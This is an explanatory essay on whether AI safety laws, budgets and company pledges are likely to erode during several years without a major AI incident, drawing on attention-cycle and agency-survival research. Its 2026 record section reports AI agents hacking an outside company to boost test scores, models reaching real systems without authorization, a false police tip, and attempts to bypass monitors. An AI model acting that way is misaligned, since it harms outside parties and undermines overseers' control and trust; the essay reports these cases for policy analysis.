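# Will AI safety commitments survive several quiet years without a major incident?

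## AI safety commitments and what a quiet period means

An AI safety commitment is a pledge, budget, team or legal duty meant to reduce severe harm from artificial intelligence. Governments and AI companies have made many since 2023, mostly out of worry about harms that had not yet happened. If several years pass without a disaster, the commitments may hold, or they may weaken as the worry fades.

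Whether AI safety commitments will survive several quiet years is a conditional question, so the answer should assume that no disaster occurs, however likely one is. Legislatures tend to add rules after a disaster, so a forecast that averages the calm and disaster cases describes neither. For example, if a hypothetical law has a 60% chance of losing force in calm years and a 10% chance after a disaster, and the two cases are equally likely, the average is 35%. That is 25 percentage points too low for calm years and 25 points too high after a disaster.

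Several years without a major incident could mean that the danger was never large, that the safeguards worked, or that everyone was lucky. Legislators and executives will have to decide whether to keep paying for safeguards without knowing which explanation is right.

### Pledges, budgets and statutes

Most safety commitments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers run evaluations to test what these models can do and how they behave, including whether they could help someone make a weapon and whether they try to get around restrictions. A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable models and responding to dangerous results.

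Companies commit themselves by publishing safety frameworks, employing safety teams and making promises. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes risk reports under it every three to six months (Anthropic, 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a narrower promise in September 2026, when it paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident of better safeguards (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Companies have also made joint promises, including an agreement that the US administration prefers to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Companies can drop their pledges whenever they want, and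 some have already softened theirs.

Governments also fund their own evaluations, such as those by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Congress sets the department's funding one year at a time, so it can shrink the center by appropriating less, without a vote specifically on AI safety.

A statute turns a commitment into a legal duty. California's SB 53 is the most useful example, because it makes a company's own safety framework enforceable in court.

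### The laws on the books in December 2026

Four laws matter most for frontier models. California's and the European Union's bind developers today, and the duties under New York's and Illinois's begin on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Duties begin | Enforcer and maximum penalty | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Probably none |
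| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Probably none |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | European Commission; 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within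 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. The statute has no sunset provision, so it will not expire if the legislature fails to renew it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes similar duties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures with the state, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after reaching a deal with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act as in line with California's, with the state's financial regulator writing and enforcing the rules.

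Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in any state. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the company's documents and must report on whether the company substantially complied. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final text does not. Under a draft federal bill that DLA Piper (2026) describes, the federal government would license such auditors.

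Illinois legislators modeled SB 315 largely on the California and New York acts (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). New York had moved toward California's text, so a sunset provision in either act would depart from the template. The three states matter beyond their borders because, by lawmakers' estimate, they make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

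The EU AI Act is a much broader law, covering uses of AI from hiring to policing. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026. The Act has no expiry date, though the Commission must review it periodically.

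### Where the line for a major incident falls

A major incident is an event traced to AI that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A quiet period is a run of years with no major incident, even if there are smaller harms or near misses.

The numbers come from SB 53, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The statute is narrower than the definition above because the model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A crash of AI-controlled trains that killed 60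 people would be a major incident but would probably fall outside SB 53. The broader definition is better for a political forecast because voters would hardly care how the harm happened.

SB 53 does not count a fall in share prices as damage to property. That exclusion is worth keeping, because without it a brief drop in the stock market could end a quiet period.

The figure of 50 has no scientific basis, and the draft that contained the audit duty had set the line at more than 100 people. An event must also be "traced to AI" to count. If criminals used a model to prepare an attack and investigators never found out, the attack would not count, and the public would not react to it as an AI disaster either.

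### The record of 2026

The deaths that people most often blame on AI in 2026 are suicides. Families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* follows their cases in a San Francisco court. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued the company the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These claims remain allegations. Moen (2026) reviewed the dockets in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and found that, as of October 25, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

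None of these cases would be a major incident even if every family won, because each death is a separate event. The statute's three paths would also fit them poorly, since a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has not escaped anyone's control or helped build a weapon.

The year's other group of incidents involved models breaking into computer systems. In July Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In a worse case at OpenAI, known as the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated through a message board and hacked an outside company to improve their results on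 a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe incident the company had seen. By late September, Mills reported, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior. Some occurred in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most are not known to have harmed anyone.

On October 9, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026). The police site flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators (Slashdot, *Claude Sent Police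 a Fake Murder Tip*, 2026). A test model also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases in its report to be minimal.

The hacking cases resemble the paths in SB 53, in which a model attacks a computer system or escapes its developer's control without human direction. None comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so by this definition 2026 looks like a quiet year so far. Several of these events are better described as near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not.

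A lower threshold would change that verdict. The OECD's monitor separates AI "incidents", where harm or a violation has occurred, from "hazards", where it plausibly could. *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the monitor, classifies the government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June as a hazard because nobody had yet come to harm. The Hugging Face hack would presumably count as an incident under those definitions, so the year would not count as quiet. Adding up harm over a whole year, instead of event by event, could also change the verdict if courts eventually held chatbots responsible for enough of the deaths.

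SB 53 itself sets a lower threshold, the "critical safety incident," which includes any death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a frontier model. It also includes cases without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. Mills lists attempts to bypass monitors among the episodes under investigation. It is arguable whether any of them meets the legal definition, and outsiders may not find out soon because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

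Because the threshold for a major incident is high, a quiet period may still include incidents that draw political attention. On October 9 the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures by declaring that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents, a process it called "not optional". The Hugging Face incident and the ones that followed it led top AI executives to call for a slowdown. Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda a focusing event, and in 2026 some events far below the threshold partly had that effect. A forecast about quiet years therefore has to allow for years without a major incident in which AI safety is still in the news every week.

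### Five routes of erosion

Erosion is the loss of a commitment's force. It can come by repeal, expiry, budget cuts, weaker wording or non-enforcement.

Repeal is the most visible way for a safety commitment to end. A legislature repeals a law, or a company withdraws a pledge. Federal law can also preempt, or displace, a state law, which has the same effect without a vote by the state legislature. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

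A commitment can expire because nobody renews it. None of the four laws appears to be at risk of this, but an accord between AI companies and one president's White House could easily lapse when that presidency ends.

Budget cuts leave a law's text unchanged but remove the people who carry it out. California's SB 53 offers a small example of how a law can depend on funding. One section sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but although that section is already in the law, it takes effect only if the legislature votes money for it.

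Weaker wording is harder to judge from outside, because some rewording is sensible. When New York amended the RAISE Act, it narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties and replaced a test based on computing power with one based on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the core transparency duties survived largely intact and that the change may make it easier to comply in several states at once. A law can also weaken without any change to its wording. SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 operations, so if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the law won't cover them. A state department must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature is free to ignore them.

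Non-enforcement leaves a duty in place, but nobody makes the company perform it. SB 53 lets safety staff sue over breaches of its whistleblower protections, but only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of its other duties. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The White House's reporting mandate is weaker still because the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear, as Curi and colleagues pointed out. Postponing a law's start date, as legislators have done with some AI laws, has the same effect during the delay.

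The routes can combine to leave a commitment in place on paper but not in practice. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a month of outside testing before each release, and after three quiet years the company changes this to testing "where appropriate". SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so the company only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it then follows the new framework, the attorney general has no case. The statute is unchanged, and the company can truthfully say it complies with California law even though it has dropped the month of testing.

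A count of laws still in force would therefore be a poor measure of whether safety commitments have survived. Better evidence would be how many people do safety work, which evaluations they complete before release, what the frameworks require companies to do, and whether any regulator has imposed a fine.

People disagree about how a quiet period will affect safety commitments mostly because they disagree about what causes those commitments to change. Some expect safety effort to fade along with public concern, drawing on the economist Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which concern about a problem rises and then fades while the problem remains. Others expect laws, agencies and professional staff, once they exist, to last long after the public has stopped paying attention. Others argue that calm matters little because competition between companies and between countries weakens commitments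 whether or not anything goes wrong. And some see quiet years as evidence that the risk was smaller than people feared, in which case lighter rules would be the right response.

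## The view that safety effort fades with public attention

Safety work costs money every year, and when it succeeds, no incident occurs. Testing a model delays its release, inspectors need salaries, and a company that skips a test will usually face no consequences, so somebody always has a reason to cut back. Cutting back is risky for a politician or a chief executive while voters are frightened, but after a few quiet years hardly anyone would notice.

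### Downs's cycle and focusing events

The best-known version of this argument comes from Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. Downs thought that what Americans regard as a crisis depends less on how bad conditions are than on a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. The cycle has five stages:

1. Pre-problem. Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed.
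2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. The public suddenly becomes aware of the problem, often because of a dramatic series of events. People are frightened, but also confident that society can solve it soon.
3. Realizing the cost. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from large groups, partly because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit many people.
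4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem because it threatens them, and some get bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage.
5. Post-problem. The issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs predicted that effort in the quiet years would fall well below its peak, but not to zero. He expected new agencies and programs to outlive the attention that created them, and he thought a problem that had been through the cycle would get more attention on average than one the public had yet to discover.

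Political scientists call an event that sets off public alarm a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. Thomas Birkland later gave it a stricter definition, which is discussed in *During Disaster*, a paper on COVID-19 that he co-wrote (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must fall mainly on one place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

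A major incident can change the law quickly. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues point out that the opportunity for change lasts only about as long as the public and the media stay focused on the disaster and the recovery. A single event often creates no such opportunity. School shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because on such divisive issues each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

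Birkland is more optimistic than Downs because he thinks an event can produce lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. If he is right, attention matters more for making rules than for keeping them. Quiet years would still be a problem for AI, because legislators would get few chances to strengthen a rule. A rule that stays the same can become less effective as models change, as California's computing threshold could.

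### How quickly homeowners forget a flood

Flood insurance is a cleaner measure of fading concern than opinion polls, because homeowners decide every year whether to pay for it again. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied how Americans' purchases change after a flood. His data cover 18 years, about 27 million annual policies and 643 floods that the president declared disasters. These floods hit 92% of the counties in the sample at least once.

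Gallagher tracked insurance purchases in each community before and after a flood. He assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant and that, given its geography and the trend over time, the year in which a flood strikes is random. The federal government sets the premiums and barely changes them after a flood, so if the risk is also constant, a jump in purchases should reflect a change in what homeowners believe.

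The number of flood insurance policies rose by as much as 9% after a flood and then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When another flood hit the same community, purchases jumped and declined in the same way.

Homeowners in communities that stayed dry also bought more insurance if they shared a television market with a flooded community. Local stations in those markets ran three times as many stories about flooding as usual. The increase in insurance was a third as large as in flooded communities, and it lasted six years. It did not depend on how far away the flood was or on whether the flooded community had a similar history of floods. These homeowners seem to have reacted to the coverage regardless of its relevance to their own risk.

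People who worry about a major AI incident are more like the television viewers than the flood victims. No such incident has happened, so nearly all of them know about the danger second-hand. If the analogy holds, their concern will start out weaker than the victims' and disappear sooner.

A homeowner who considered all 50 years of flood records would barely react to one more flood. Gallagher concluded that people either forget old floods or move away, and that newcomers do not know about them. Flood insurance take-up fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers are part of the reason. Legislatures and AI companies have turnover too, so a safety rule can lose its defenders even if nobody changes their mind.

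The study also gives a reason to doubt that fading would be ruinous, because only the extra 9% faded. Most insured homeowners did not need a recent flood to persuade them, and the national total grew from about 2 million policies in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007. Recent alarm probably accounts for a larger share of today's AI safety effort than of flood insurance, because most of the AI commitments date from after 2023, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

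Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing flood insurance policies could keep purchases at the level they reach just after a flood. CAISI's yearly budget resembles an annual policy, while SB 53, which has no expiry date, resembles one that renews automatically. Fading attention should therefore hurt budgets sooner than statutes.

### Production and protection

The psychologist James Reason described a similar kind of forgetting inside organizations, which trade off production (the work that brings in money) against protection (the work that prevents accidents). Production has the advantage because its results are easy to see. The website Work Safety Hub gives the example of a shop, which can count its customers and sales. But managers find it hard to judge the level of risk, and therefore how much protection they need.

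Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, drew on Karl Weick's description of safety as a "dynamic non-event". Keeping a dangerous system stable takes constant adjustment, but an observer sees only that nothing went wrong. People then assume that nothing will go wrong if they carry on as before, while the demands of production are impossible to ignore.

The anthropologist Constance Perin used the phrase "the unrocked boat" to describe how safeguards eroded in the largely event-free years before the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London. James Reason thought the phrase fitted many other disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the collapse of Barings Bank. Shortly before Barings failed, managers in London noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said there was no excuse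 for not making this the highest priority, but something else had always been more pressing.

Safeguards can also decay while people put more effort into them. From the early 1860s to the late 1880s, when Britain was not at war with any major power, Royal Navy captains won promotion by making their ships shine. Crews took armored watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they were no longer watertight. In quiet years, an AI company could similarly publish longer, better-looking safety reports about weaker tests.

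These examples show that calm can erode safeguards, but not how often it does. Reason chose most of them because a disaster followed, so a railway that kept its safeguards through twenty quiet years would not be on the list.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) wrote that an organization's conversion to safety after a bad accident is often short-lived. He recommended collecting data on near misses, so that people have something to be wary of when there are no accidents.

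### Does AI meet Downs's conditions?

Downs thought that only some social problems go through the cycle, and that these generally have three characteristics: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is.

AI's most severe risks clearly meet Downs's condition that only a minority suffers from the problem. He had in mind problems that directly affect less than 15% of the population, so most people have no daily reminder of them. The families suing chatbot companies are a small minority, and nobody has suffered from a major incident. This could change if AI put a large share of voters out of work, which would give them a personal reason to care about it, although they might ask for help finding jobs before they asked for better tests of dangerous models.

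The condition about benefits also holds for AI. Downs's example was the ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport, which benefited car owners and the highway lobby. AI companies and their investors profit from fast releases, and customers like getting better models. Stricter testing would put all of them at a disadvantage, while its benefit would be that a disaster doesn't happen.

AI does not yet meet Downs's condition that the problem be unexciting. Downs thought that a problem has to be dramatic to hold public interest, because many people consume news as entertainment, as Simonpoli (2023) explains in a student guide to the cycle. The Hugging Face hack and the false tip to the Philadelphia police both made good stories in 2026. But excitement can wear off. When television stopped showing riots every night, interest in the problems behind them fell sharply. Whether AI follows Downs's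 cycle will probably depend on whether it remains exciting.

### Attention from Bletchley to early 2026

Governments seemed to lose interest in AI safety after 2023. The UK hosted the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November of that year. Later summits were called the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi a year later. In 2025 the UK also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US dropped "safety" from the name of the body that is now CAISI. Names are a crude sign of government interest, and the change of administration in Washington in January 2025 could explain some of these changes.

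Public concern did not fall with them. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

That does not refute Downs, because he was writing about attention. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is worrying and not think about it again for months. Something similar happened with the environment, Downs's own example. The research institute Resources for the Future reviewed about a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked about the biggest problems, but its magazine, *Resources*, reported that support for environmental protection had lasted.

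Broad support probably protects a popular safety law from repeal even when voters are paying little attention, because legislators would have to vote against it in public and voters may hear about that. Protecting testing budgets and enforcement probably takes closer attention, since a budget cut or an attorney general who brings no cases can go unnoticed.

A better test would measure attention directly. DeLeo and colleagues did this for infectious diseases by counting mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. A similar count for AI would have to separate stories about severe risks from the much larger number about products and share prices, or a boom in AI stocks would look like growing interest in safety.

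The timing of the state laws is some evidence against the fading view. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, both in the middle of the supposed lull. A defender of the view could reasonably reply that government takes time to respond. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found that reorganizations of the US federal government peak with public concern or in the period just after it. But this reply implies that the first couple of years after an alarm can be productive, and that erosion might start only later in a quiet period.

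### Action without a disaster in 2026

The US government's treatment of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is the strongest evidence that safety effort does not depend on a disaster. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top AI models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the two models, its most advanced. The suspension lasted more than two weeks (The News International, *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

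Neither model had caused a major incident. Officials appear to have acted because they feared what the models could do. Under Birkland's definition, an event can be a focusing event by revealing the possibility of future harm. A startling demonstration of a new model's abilities can therefore put AI safety on the agenda without ending a quiet period.

The evidence for that reading is weaker than it appears. According to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, the government never explained the controls. They came after the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the administration's quarrel with the company may have motivated the order as much as the models' abilities did. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

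Even if capabilities were the whole reason, the episode shows only that they can prompt a quick response. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials can easily start a system that rests on unexplained orders and informal requests, and they could let it lapse just as easily once they lost interest.

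Besides Mythos and Fable, the year's hacking incidents also drew attention. They alarmed people inside and outside the industry, and the White House's reporting mandate followed in October. This fits a pattern DeLeo and colleagues describe, in which repeated experience of a problem makes new policy possible when a single event would not.

### Can new capabilities keep replacing disasters?

The flood study suggests that alarming new models can sustain concern, as long as they keep coming. Suppose a new model alarms people and their concern then declines steadily to nothing over nine years, roughly as in the flooded communities. If an equally alarming model appeared every three years, concern would never fall below two-thirds of its peak. Developers release new models much more often, so concern could fade several times faster than it does after a flood and still stay high.

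New models would keep public attention steady only if each were as alarming as the last. If each one drew 80% as much attention as the one before, the fifth would draw about 41% as much as the first. Some decline seems likely, because when the government withdraws a model as a security risk, restores it within three weeks and nothing terrible follows, people have some reason to take the next warning less seriously.

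Frequent releases could make public attention fade faster. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish sudden events from indicators, the statistics that show a problem gradually getting worse. Indicators often fail to attract attention without something more dramatic, although they can have a similar effect to a sudden event when they accumulate fast enough. A model that is slightly better than last month's is more like an indicator than an event. A company that releases twelve small improvements in a year may therefore cause less alarm than one that makes the same progress in a single step.

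New capabilities also draw attention to benefits and foreign competition, as well as to danger. If a model finds a promising drug, many people will want the next model sooner. Others will worry mainly that a foreign competitor might build it first.

If AI progress slowed, public attention would probably fall, but so would some of the danger, because much of the concern is about models that do not exist yet. Some weakening of safety commitments would then do limited harm. Existing models would still need safeguards, especially as more people learned how to misuse them.

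It would be worse if progress stayed fast and people got used to it. Downs thought conditions are usually worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, so for the issues he studied, attention tended to fade from a problem that was already improving. With AI, attention could fade while the possible harm is still growing, because that harm grows as models get more capable. By the fourth quiet year, people might see the release of a model far more dangerous than Mythos 5 as a routine product update.

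Near misses could keep safety effort from fading, but only if people hear about them. Some of the most alarming information in 2026 came from Anthropic's own disclosures. Reason quotes a Soviet nuclear engineer who said that for 35 years, people in the Soviet nuclear industry did not tell one another about accidents at their plants, so everything seemed safe until Chernobyl. The public will learn little from the anonymized totals published under SB 53. A company that saw Anthropic get bad publicity for its candor might decide to disclose no more than the law requires, and a quiet period would then seem to have had fewer near misses than it did.

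## The view that institutions outlast attention

Downs wrote that institutions and programs created in response to public alarm "almost always persist" after the public loses interest. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in the War on Poverty. By 1972 poverty was no longer a central public issue, but the office was still open, and many of its programs had done well with far less money than a decisive attack on poverty would have needed.

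Congress replaced the office with a successor in the mid-1970s, and that body closed in 1981. But Head Start, the preschool program that the office launched, has outlasted both by decades. Whether institutions outlast attention depends partly on whether a program outlasting its agency counts as survival.

### What happened after the peak

Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's claim on US federal organizations. They used the government's official manual to code 2,071 organizational changes between March 1933 and July 1982. A change could be an initiation (a new organization), a succession (one or more new organizations replacing an old one) or a termination (abolition without a replacement).

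Activity in most policy areas rose to a peak and then declined, as Downs would have predicted, but it did not return to its old level. In five areas, including welfare, education and transportation, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because defense is one of the five, and the Cold War could easily explain why activity there stayed high after the 1940s. Abolishing an agency also counts as activity, although new organizations tended to be founded more often after the peak too.

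The government replaced organizations about three times as often as it abolished them outright. The paper's tables list 786 initiations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations. In commerce and labor, successions grew from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s, as officials reworked the organizations the New Deal had created.

### Why rules are hard to remove

To repeal a law, somebody has to write a bill, get time for it on the legislature's calendar and win a majority, usually in two chambers. Then a president or governor normally has to sign it. Defenders of the law can keep it by blocking the repeal at any one of these steps. Inattention also helps the law survive, because legislators too busy to strengthen a rule are often too busy to repeal it.

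A program can also create its own defenders. Political scientists call this policy feedback. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes it as programs altering the political arena in which policymaking happens. Paul Pierson, who did much to develop the idea, argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programs less than they had hoped, largely because recipients were ready to defend the programs.

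The same thing happens on a smaller scale around an agency. Its staff have jobs and professional standards to protect, and its contractors want the next contract. Peters and Hogwood add that its clients may have a legal right to be consulted about changes. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule can't get that money back, and repeal would help competitors who never spent it.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik examined why some reforms last and others quietly come undone, using cases from farm subsidies to emissions trading. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, he said that durable policies tend to build a coalition with a stake in them, encourage investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents.

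According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a review of Patashnik's book, airline deregulation abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had advocated for the old system, and drove the airlines that had gained most from regulation into bankruptcy. New airlines also appeared, and carriers invested in routes that suited the new market. Policy feedback can therefore entrench the removal of a safeguard as firmly as the safeguard itself.

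Patashnik gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes. He argues that interest groups matter more in the long run, because they notice changes in regulations and tax rules that most voters never hear about. If he is right, AI safety laws could last without much public attention, as long as somebody with money or votes wants to keep them.

*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate*, a 2012 article, compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s or 1990s. Only the National Endowment for the Arts survived, and the article attributes this kind of resilience to a vibrant network of supporters. The comparison fits this account, but with only one survivor, other explanations are hard to rule out.

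These mechanisms do little to protect a company's own pledge, which the company can undo without a bill or vote. The view that institutions last mainly concerns statutes and public agencies.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973.

David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Of the 426 federal agencies he followed, all created from 1946 onward, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

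The two studies cover different lengths of time, so they are best compared by hazard rate, the chance that a surviving agency ends in a given year. For Kaufman's agencies, a constant hazard rate *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)^50 = 148/175, which makes *h* about 0.3%. In Lewis's data, 251 agencies ended over 6,550 agency-years (one agency existing for one year), a rate of 3.8%. At that rate, only about 14% of Kaufman's agencies would have lasted the fifty years.

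Patashnik cites a third estimate, for federal programs, by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell. They found that each year, a program in its first ten years has about a 1% chance of being terminated outright and a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially.

| What the researchers followed | Hazard rate per year | Share ended after five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies already alive in 1923 | 0.3% | 2% |
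| Federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 3.8% | 18% |
| Federal programs in their first ten years | 1% | 5% |

Kaufman's and Lewis's results probably differ mostly because they counted different agencies. Kaufman compared two snapshots, so an agency that opened in 1942 and closed in 1946 would appear in neither. The 1923 list also left out many fragile agencies because they had already closed. Kaufman looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be safer than elsewhere.

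The agencies in these studies also faced different outside events. Lewis's period included the Korean, Vietnam and Persian Gulf wars, and the hazard rate was more than twice as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government to mobilize.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff kept doing some of the same work elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) say in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that the government often ends agencies but rarely gives up the commitments they carried out.

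Lewis's rate is the better guide to whether a particular new AI body will still exist in five years, because AI bodies are young. The rate for programs is closer to the chance that the government stops doing the work at all. Both rates come from the federal government, so neither is a forecast for a state law, but they make outright abolition within a few quiet years look unlikely.

### The first decade is the most dangerous

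Carpenter and Lewis reanalyzed 398 of the agencies and found that an agency's risk of being terminated starts low, peaks about five years after its creation, and then mostly declines. In some of their models, the peak comes as late as year twelve.

They explain the pattern with a model of how politicians learn. An agency's failures are rare and costly, so a politician has to judge it from a handful of bad events. Let *Z(t)* be the total losses an agency has caused by year *t*, and let *λ* be the yearly losses that an average agency causes. The politician keeps track of

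*S(t) = Z(t) − λt*

and closes the agency when *S(t)* passes a threshold. The threshold is the cost of closing the agency plus an allowance for the value of waiting, because closure is almost impossible to reverse. A new agency has no record, so it is safe at first. The worst agencies reveal themselves over the next several years and close, which leaves a better group with a lower hazard rate.

In this model, an agency that causes no losses gets further from closure every year, because *S(t)* falls as *λt* grows and *Z(t)* stays constant. But the model concerns politicians who still want the job done and are deciding whether this agency can do it. It leaves out legislators who decide after four quiet years that the job doesn't need doing, which is the main worry about AI.

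Laws follow a similar pattern. Patashnik cites *Congress in Reverse*, in which Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead found that a federal law's chance of repeal rises until about a decade after enactment. The California, New York and Illinois acts are so new that, on this pattern, their chance of repeal would still be rising throughout a quiet period lasting until 2031.

Elections also appear to matter a great deal. Lewis found that an agency's hazard rate was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the one in office at its creation, and about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Together, these effects more than tripled the hazard rate when control passed completely from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

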